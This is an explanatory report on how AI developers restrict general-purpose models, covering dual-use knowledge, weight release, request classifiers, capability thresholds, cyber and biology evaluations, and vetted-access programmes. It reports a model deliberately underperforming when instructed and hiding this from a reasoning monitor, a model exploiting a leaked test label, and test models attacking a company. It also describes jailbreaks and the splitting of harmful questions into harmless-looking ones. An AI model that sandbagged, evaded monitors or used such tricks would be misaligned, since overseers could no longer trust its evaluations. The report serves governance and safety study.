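# Restricting access to general-purpose AI models: by what they can do or by how they are used

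## What is the difference between restricting a capability and restricting a use?

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained neural network that people use for many unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software or planning laboratory work. Some of those tasks can end in serious harm, and the company that built the model, or the government with authority over that company, can try to prevent that harm in two broad ways. A *capability-based restriction* applies because of what a model could produce, whatever the user has done or intends. For example, a company might keep a model off the market because it can write working cyberattacks. A *use-based restriction* depends on what users ask for, what they do or what purpose they declare. The company might instead sell the same model widely and close the accounts of people who write phishing emails with it.

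Restricting a capability also takes it away from honest users, while restricting a use depends on recognising misuse early enough from the available evidence.

Much of the detail depends on the difference between a model and the product around it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, define the model as the trained network with its numerical parameters, or weights. The system is the interface, data pipelines and safety filters that a company builds around the model. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through a controlled channel, such as a chat product or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, keeping or removing the filters as they choose.

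### Dual use

Knowledge is dual-use when it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, the same search for a flaw in a program can help someone repair it or break in through it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The person asking might be a criminal or a professional whom the network's owner has hired to test it.

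The wording of requests like these does not show whether an answer would do harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls them grey-zone requests and points out that an attacker can exploit them by breaking one plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones that a model will answer. Developers worry that the answers will provide *uplift*, which is help beyond what the user could get from other available sources, such as a search engine.

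A tool with one purpose is easier to restrict. DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people, had so little legitimate use that Anderljung and Hazell count it among the capabilities that should preferably not exist. They consider MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxicity, a harder case. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 laptop and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. But because toxicity can be computed, a company hosting the program could block every compound above a certain level and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for access to the blocked ones.

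A general-purpose model has no setting that blocks harmful uses and leaves the others intact. OpenAI (2020) advertised its first commercial interface as suitable for "virtually any English language task", so nobody could list in advance what people would do with it. The knowledge needed to explain a disease to a patient also overlaps with the knowledge that would help somebody spread it.

Anderljung and Hazell express the resulting choice, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, as a product of four ratios:

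(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

When the result is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and a filter stops 90% of the misuses along with 5% of the legitimate uses. If stopping a request removes all of its harm or benefit, the filter is worthwhile only when the average misuse does more than about 555 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. Help with a pandemic weapon would easily do that much harm, but help with one more spam email probably would not. The third ratio depends on how much the person setting the limit knows about the user and the request, which varies a good deal with where the limit applies.

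### Five points of control

A developer first decides whether to publish a model's weights. At that point it knows how the model performed in tests but not who will run it, and if it publishes them, it will not find out later. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, stress that copies of a downloadable model spread without oversight and that nobody can retract them. Filters that ship with the weights offer little protection. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Publishing only part of the software does not help much either. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes how Microsoft released its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either got no text or found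 a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot. Shevlane concludes that developers should let people use the tool but keep the information needed to rebuild it, which in practice means running the model on their own servers.

A developer that keeps the weights still has to decide whether to let outsiders use the model at all, and that decision again rests on evidence about the model. Developers may set a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which they require added protection. Governments can do the same, or can fall back on a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation used as a proxy for capability. Developers can also weaken the model before release, as OpenAI did when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Such changes can be crude. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber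 defenders better AI than attackers have, warns that changes to a model's general functionality have side effects well outside cybersecurity, while controls that affect only cyber abilities are narrower but in some cases need further research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, could make the model useless to legitimate researchers if it is applied to everyone.

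Access can also depend on who the user is. *Vetted access* is fuller access for people or organisations whose identity and work somebody has checked. The checker learns a name, an employer, a stated purpose and perhaps a biosafety certificate, but cannot know what the person will later type. More powerful models can require more checking. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous use for educational systems, registration for research systems, and vetting of both the organisation and its purpose for the most capable ones. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a basic commercial identity check at under $2 per user, though the check provides only some deterrence and a name for investigators to look up afterwards.

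Once a user has access, the provider can screen each request. A *request classifier* is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. The provider can now see exactly what the user is asking, but it usually knows very little about who they are. Users can say in the chat that they are doctors or penetration testers, but Wybitul objects that anyone can make that up. So classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (*false positives*) and let harmful ones through (*false negatives*). Some users deliberately cause false negatives with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Google DeepMind's paper describes combining screening with vetting by checking a user's permission only when a request calls on a dual-use capability, so that the rest of the model can stay open to far more people.

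Finally, the provider can look at an account's history. One request for a persuasive email to an accountant is not suspicious, but two hundred requests for such emails, each to a different employee of the same bank, are. Anderljung and Hazell suggest flagging users who consistently produce suspicious content, then investigating them or reducing their access. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US government on open model weights, reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. However, attackers who practise *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may spread their requests over thousands of fake accounts, and each account's history may look ordinary.

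Later points of intervention provide better evidence of misuse but leave less time to act on it. By the time an account's history strongly suggests misuse, its owner already has some of the model's answers. Societies accept that delay for most crimes, and the police mainly pursue offenders after the fact. Societies don't accept it for chemical weapons, so treaties and export rules restrict the precursor chemicals.

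### From GPT-2 to hosted access

OpenAI first faced the problem when deciding whether to release a model's weights. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI declined to release the full model for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and published a version less than a tenth of the size. In May it released a model of about 350 million parameters and called its approach *staged release*, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, smallest first, so that people had time to study each before the next arrived. It gave the larger versions early to partners in AI and security research. In August it released a model of 774 million parameters and said that malicious use of that model could still change the plan for the full one.

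OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could train the model further to write propaganda. This was fairly weak evidence of safety, because people who run downloaded weights have no reason to tell the developer what they are doing, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Staged release was a temporary capability-based restriction. It delayed the release of each larger model, but OpenAI could not recall a model once it had published the weights.

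In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API. It admitted only approved customers with approved purposes, and reviewed every application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who its end users would be. It cut off access for harassment, spam and deception. Its motives were partly commercial, since sales paid for research and few customers could have run so large a model themselves. But OpenAI also argued that hosting was safer because it could adjust access later. Experience partly supported this. After about two years, OpenAI found that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most, so a rule fixed before release would have targeted the wrong uses.

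### One model in two forms

By 2026 developers were using most of these controls together. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a consolidation of the practice that began with GPT-2 rather than a sharp break from it. Anthropic's case is instructive because the model stays the same while the restrictions vary.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software infrastructure, under the name Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both use the same model and cost the same at launch. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier blocked a request, an older and less capable model,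 Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told of the switch. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it is called *fallback*. In the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, fallback reduces the average effect on legitimate uses, since a wrongly blocked user still gets some help. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

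Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. For selected biology researchers, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A vetted user can therefore get access to one subject without getting access to everything the model can do. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, so the arrangement also covers account history.

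The restrictions changed with the next version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Ordinary users could search software for vulnerabilities but still could not have the model write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. This divides the cybersecurity example of dual use roughly where the needs of defenders and attackers begin to differ. The versions described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, keep the basic design. There is still one model, and organisations apply for its Mythos form through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications now send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to the newer Opus 5.

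### Where the labels blur

How a restriction works can be a poor guide to whether it limits a use or a capability. Fable 5's biology classifier inspects individual requests, as a restriction on use might, but in effect it restricted a capability because Anthropic deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. People who wanted help reading a lab result lost access to the model's full ability in biology, as did people who wanted to build a weapon. This was a *subject-wide block*, a classifier setting that stops nearly all requests on a subject, including harmless ones.

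The same classifier can move from one kind of restriction towards the other. Anthropic describes a *safety margin* of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks as a precaution. In August 2026 the company narrowed this margin, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. One way to classify a setting is to ask whether an innocent user could get the full model by asking an innocent question on the same subject. At launch, users almost never could for biology. After August they could for symptoms and schoolwork, but still not for virology or drug design.

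Vetting also combines the two kinds of restriction. A developer vets users because of what the model can do, but decides each case on evidence about the person, including their declared purpose. Researchers disagree about how to classify such measures, and two of the field's standard discussions put the same filter in opposite categories. Shevlane classes vetting, content rules and limits on the range of capabilities as "use controls". Anderljung and Hazell class content filters and bans on particular users as interventions on capabilities, because they focus on what a given person can do with the model's help.

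### What triggers a limit, and whom it binds

Some of this confusion goes away if one asks separately what sets a restriction off and who has to live with it.

| Restriction | What triggers it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 (2019) | What the model could produce | Everyone except OpenAI and its partners |
| OpenAI reviews applications built on GPT-3 (2020) | The purpose and design of the application | The applicant |
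| Anthropic blocks biology on Fable 5 (June 2026) | The subject of the request | Every Fable 5 user without special access |
| A provider closes an account for abuse | The user's conduct | The account holder |
| The US government bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | What the model could produce | Foreign nationals, whatever their use |

The US order of 12 June, in the last row, is unusual because it responded to a capability and to a dispute over a possible jailbreak, but restricted people by nationality, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law also has *end-use controls*, which depend on the purpose or recipient as well as the item.

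Complaints about a restriction can likewise concern either column, and the remedies differ. If the trigger is too broad, the developer needs a more precise classifier. Anthropic's August revision was a remedy of this kind for patients and students, but it did little for professional biologists. Their requests remained blocked because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may need the same answer. Since no classifier can tell the two apart from the request alone, the restriction eases for these biologists only when somebody checks who they are and exempts them.

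## How do developers decide that a capability needs restricting?

Anthropic blocked biology on Fable 5 before the public had used the model, so it had to rely on evidence about what the model could do. Large developers organise such evidence around capability thresholds, which they publish in advance. Unlike compute thresholds, capability thresholds are based on tests of the model.

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a scenario of misuse. In one of OpenAI's, a person with basic scientific training tries to make a known pathogen. OpenAI hypothesizes that the main obstacle for that person today is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind that experts rarely write down. It therefore tests whether a model can help a novice fix experiments that go wrong. For TroubleshootingBench, one of four tests of this ability, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures from their own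 laboratory work, planted errors in them and asked 156 questions about the resulting failures. Twelve other experts answered the same questions, and OpenAI set its warning level at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of how it tested the model.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), such warning levels are only "indicative". A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's management accepts or rejects. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as having reached the "High" level, which requires a set of protections.

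The table gives the current definitions. Anthropic's come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the labels CB-1 and CB-2 from its system cards.

| Level | Ability that triggers it | Protection that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe | Request classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks, security for the weights |
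| Anthropic CB-2 | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | The model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can run the whole production process through connected equipment | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
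| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | The model alone can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and execute novel attacks from a stated goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

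OpenAI's capability levels cover only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines the required protection much more loosely. At the High level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this wording for not specifying how much assurance would be enough.

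Developers also revise the definitions. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered any model that could significantly help expert-backed teams to build weapons far worse than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this covered many existing models because they make people more productive. Under the new wording, the model must stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the disaster need only be comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old wording did need fixing, because a threshold that every recent model crosses cannot help a developer decide which models to restrict. But the company that wants to sell the model also writes the definition and runs most of the tests, and outsiders see mainly what it publishes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes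 Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic made its best-known restriction outside these thresholds. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic concluded that general release could speed up attacks as well as defence, and in April 2026 it limited the model to its Project Glasswing partners. A footnote in the system card states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone, so it may not have had to cancel a launch.

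The standard cyber tests contributed little to the decision. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, lists a score of 100% on Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and 0.83 on CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce known flaws in real software. A perfect score on Cybench does not show how far a model's abilities exceed what the puzzles require. The attacks on current browsers and operating systems were better evidence.

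Anthropic did apply its thresholds to biology. More than a dozen experts tried to use the model to plan a catastrophic attack and rated its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a median of 2 would point to CB-1, and that a rating of 4 from a third of the experts would point to CB-2. The median was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

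In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, against 6.6 for the ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered a result below 1.8 notable. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but found it "hard to be confident" about CB-1 and applied the protections anyway.

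### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

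One of the headline results was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted it. On one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and broke in with that. So OpenAI assembled 20 V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had found along the way. Other tests gave these results:

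| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (best of four tries) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind that isolates untrusted code and files | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many stages | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

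OpenAI's experts also tested whether Astra could attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and could then step in only for safety and to check results. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

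These results are impressive, but the definition of Critical covers "many" hardened systems and flaws of every severity, and OpenAI's own supervised attacks covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, the outside laboratory that ran the last two tests in the table, found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence could be read as falling just short of Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which makes sense if test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI assumes.

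When a model reaches Critical, the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after models it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) describes the incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI held back some larger training runs until 28 August, added monitoring and trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. On 3 September it released Astra broadly but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Crossing a threshold obliges a developer to add protection, but it does not decide whether the public gets the model. OpenAI sold the public a model above its highest cyber threshold, five months after Anthropic had kept back a model that had crossed no cyber threshold.

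### Predicting a virus shell

A test from gene therapy shows how much interpretation a score can require. Doctors can deliver a working gene to a patient's cells inside the shell of an adeno-associated virus (AAV). Engineers alter the shell to improve the treatment, but some alterations keep it from assembling properly, and identifying them takes laboratory work. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, measured how well many altered shells assembled and did not publish the results, so models could not have memorised them.

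In OpenAI's version of the test, the model receives 5,000 altered sequences, each with a measured value for how well the shell assembles compared with that of AAV9, a natural form of the virus. The values are base-2 logarithms, so 0 means equally well, 1 means twice as well and −1 means half as well. The model then predicts the values of 1,100 sequences whose measurements it has not seen. It can write and run programs, search the web and use numerical summaries of the sequences from a protein language model, an AI system trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

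OpenAI compares the order of the predictions with the order of the measurements, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of sequences and d is the difference between a sequence's predicted rank and its measured rank. The formula assumes no ties. A perfect ordering scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A simple method built on the protein language model ESM-2 scored 0.288, while Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529.

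Astra's lead over ESM-2 is less remarkable than it looks, because Astra could draw on a protein model's summaries and a specialist could probably improve on a simple baseline. Anthropic got a stronger result from its own version of the test. It reported in June that Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated protein language models using only biological reasoning, without being explicitly trained for the task.

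Better predictions let a gene-therapy company build and test fewer shells that fail. They would also save work for someone altering a dangerous virus, who has no use for changes that stop it from assembling. The score measures how well a model can link a change in a virus's genes to a change in its behaviour, but not which virus a user will ask about. Anthropic adds that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict here, so success at it falls far short of designing a pathogen.

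The two companies drew different conclusions. Anthropic cited the result to explain why Fable 5 would pass most biology requests to a weaker model. OpenAI, on expert advice, had provisionally set the warning level for a Critical ability at 0.600. Astra fell short of that level and of those for three newer biology tests, so OpenAI kept its rating at High. Whether 0.5 or 0.6 is the dangerous score depends on how much the remaining errors would slow an attacker down, which neither company can observe and which can't be determined from measurements of virus shells.

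### What a score leaves out

A low score may understate what a model can do, because refusals can lower the score and more time, better tools or further training can raise it. On a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the experts' 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers.

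High scores can also mislead. In one protein test, early versions of a model worked out that each question had exactly one right answer, because the testers had left the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting.

Tests also quickly stop being useful. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 to 76% in November. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired its internal exercise of this kind because models scored too high for it to be useful in comparing them. Anthropic has the same problem and acknowledges that it increasingly relies on trends and on reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective".

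Even an accurate score measures only ability, which is one part of what an attack requires. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between a perfect written protocol and a working virus, because producing the virus is difficult even for experts. Attackers also need materials, money and a motive. The gap is narrower in cybersecurity, where a working exploit is most of what an attack requires. A high cyber score is therefore a better reason for restriction than a high biology score, although the worst biological outcomes would be more harmful than the worst cyber ones.

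The decision ought to depend on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do with the alternatives. Suppose that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of building a weapon with a search engine, 3 in 1,000 with a new model and 2.8 in 1,000 with a model that anyone can already download. The new model's uplift over the search engine is 2 in 1,000, but withholding it would reduce the group's chance by only 0.2 in 1,000, because the group would use the downloadable model instead. Developers mostly measure the larger figure. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with the AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline helps developers notice when small increases in risk add up to a large danger, even if no single release seems to cause it. But it also overstates how much risk one company can prevent by acting alone.

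OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's virus-protocol trial included suitable comparison groups, which used only the internet or an older Claude model, but the groups were small. People using Opus 4.6 also made more critical errors than an earlier group that used the older Opus 4.5 and had more days to finish. Differences of one or two errors in such a trial are weak evidence about uplift.

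### Acting before the harm

Developers know that this evidence is indirect, and they argue that for some harms the direct evidence would be the disaster itself. OpenAI's framework describes past deployments as an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe risk may call for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". OpenAI could publish GPT-2 in stages and watch for spam because society could absorb some spam, but that approach would be unacceptable for engineered pandemics.

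Weak evidence can justify restricting a capability when the possible harm is enormous. A restriction that cut the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people by 1 in 10,000 would save an average of 100 lives a year, though in nearly every year its effect would be invisible. But a restriction that achieves nothing would look the same. If the first restriction also slowed medical research enough to cause 100 deaths a year, it would save no lives overall, and nobody can measure the lives saved or lost well. The possibility of enormous harm doesn't justify restricting more than the harm scenario requires, or keeping a restriction after better tests indicate that it isn't needed.

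Capability thresholds also cover only some harms. OpenAI applies its thresholds to a danger only if it meets several conditions, including that the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair and that people could not already cause it with older tools. In 2025 it decided that political persuasion did not meet its conditions and stopped applying the thresholds to it. OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly through restrictions on use. It bans political campaigning and lobbying with its products and investigates accounts that appear to run influence operations.

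## How does access for vetted users work?

A developer that considers a capability too dangerous for general sale can still supply it to people it trusts. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, choosing the recipients itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. In June it admitted another 150 organisations, some of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity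 agency also received access.

That made about 200 organisations, far fewer than the hospitals, banks and software projects that attackers target. Anthropic and OpenAI now also run programmes that people can apply to.

### The programmes in late 2026

Many defenders wanted such programmes because the leading models kept refusing to help them, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first had a single tier, which reduced the cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, added the Mythos models to all of them and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is part of the Daybreak suite of security products and has had two tiers since August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

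| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer asks for | What it then allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a reported flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people each | Also evidence of skill in security testing, background checks on staff, control of devices and network traffic | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
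| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people each | Also proof of authority to test critical systems, in a review conducted with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations, governments | Identity, account security, the intended defensive work | Fewer refusals from some general-purpose models |
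| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A separate approval with stronger verification | Fewer refusals from more models, and access to models trained for cybersecurity |

Access to a Mythos model no longer means full access to its cyber abilities. Independent researchers have been able to apply for access since October, but their access tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier.

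The two Daybreak tiers relax different safeguards. OpenAI screens cybersecurity requests with filters outside the model and also trains the model to refuse some of them. Blue removes the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps the trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version retrained for Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore does almost nothing for people whose job is to write exploits, though it may help a good deal with everyday defence, which this test did not cover.

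According to OpenAI, Blue users get the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only with their standard safeguards. Changing those safeguards requires Red approval, and one specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red. Even after approval, the standard safeguards stay in place until somebody turns Daybreak on for the project or the request, so a company can keep them for most of its work.

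Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In late August, Anthropic was still limiting professional biology work to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme established with the US government. This Life Sciences Verification Program was open by invitation only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November, life scientists could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detail on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons. Researchers must request the application form from their OpenAI account representative, which favours institutions that are already substantial customers.

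Neither company gives admission totals on the help pages for its cyber programmes, so it is hard to tell how selective they are.

### From application to revocation

Suppose a hospital group's security team finds unfamiliar software on a ward computer and wants Claude to help work out what it does. The team can already use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. But an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, so the team applies for Defense Access.

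An administrator applies once for the whole organisation. She shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number. She also describes the team's work. She attests that staff log in with more than a password and that the hospital replaces its API keys (the codes that let its software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and the hospital may no longer use long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

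If the hospital has an enterprise account, approval has no effect until the administrator assigns it to particular staff. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so a virologist at the same hospital would still face the biology safeguards. Approved users can still have cybersecurity requests blocked. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from the programme's earlier, single-level version, limits approval to the uses the applicant described. It rules out ransomware and "command-and-control" infrastructure, which attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. It also gives approved users a form for reporting mistaken blocks, and Anthropic staff review the reports.

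If the hospital later wants its own employees to try to break into its network, it needs Red Team Access. This takes considerably more paperwork, including a security certificate or similar proof, the team leader's name, and confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also show its skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. If the hospital hires outside testers, their firm has to apply. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews in two weeks, but in early December high demand was slowing them. The hospital keeps Defense Access while it waits. It would probably not qualify for Specialized Access, because operating critical infrastructure is not enough by itself.

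Anthropic continues to monitor the hospital after admitting it. The usual 30-day retention of Mythos data applies, and the programme requires that people be able to review what the automated monitoring flags. This could be awkward for a hospital because records of a cyberattack may contain patients' details. Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would run the automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but it was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, only customers that already have an exemption can avoid the retention rule.

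Suppose the hospital starts testing nearby clinics' computers for a fee. Its approval covers only its own systems, so it would need a second approval, for a managed service in which hospital staff operate Claude and the clinics receive only finished reports. Serving the clinics without that approval is grounds for removal. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies. If it lost access, the hospital would have to use the public models, with their blocks on malware analysis. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but the help page describes no appeal to anyone else, for them or for organisations that lose access.

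### Results without the model

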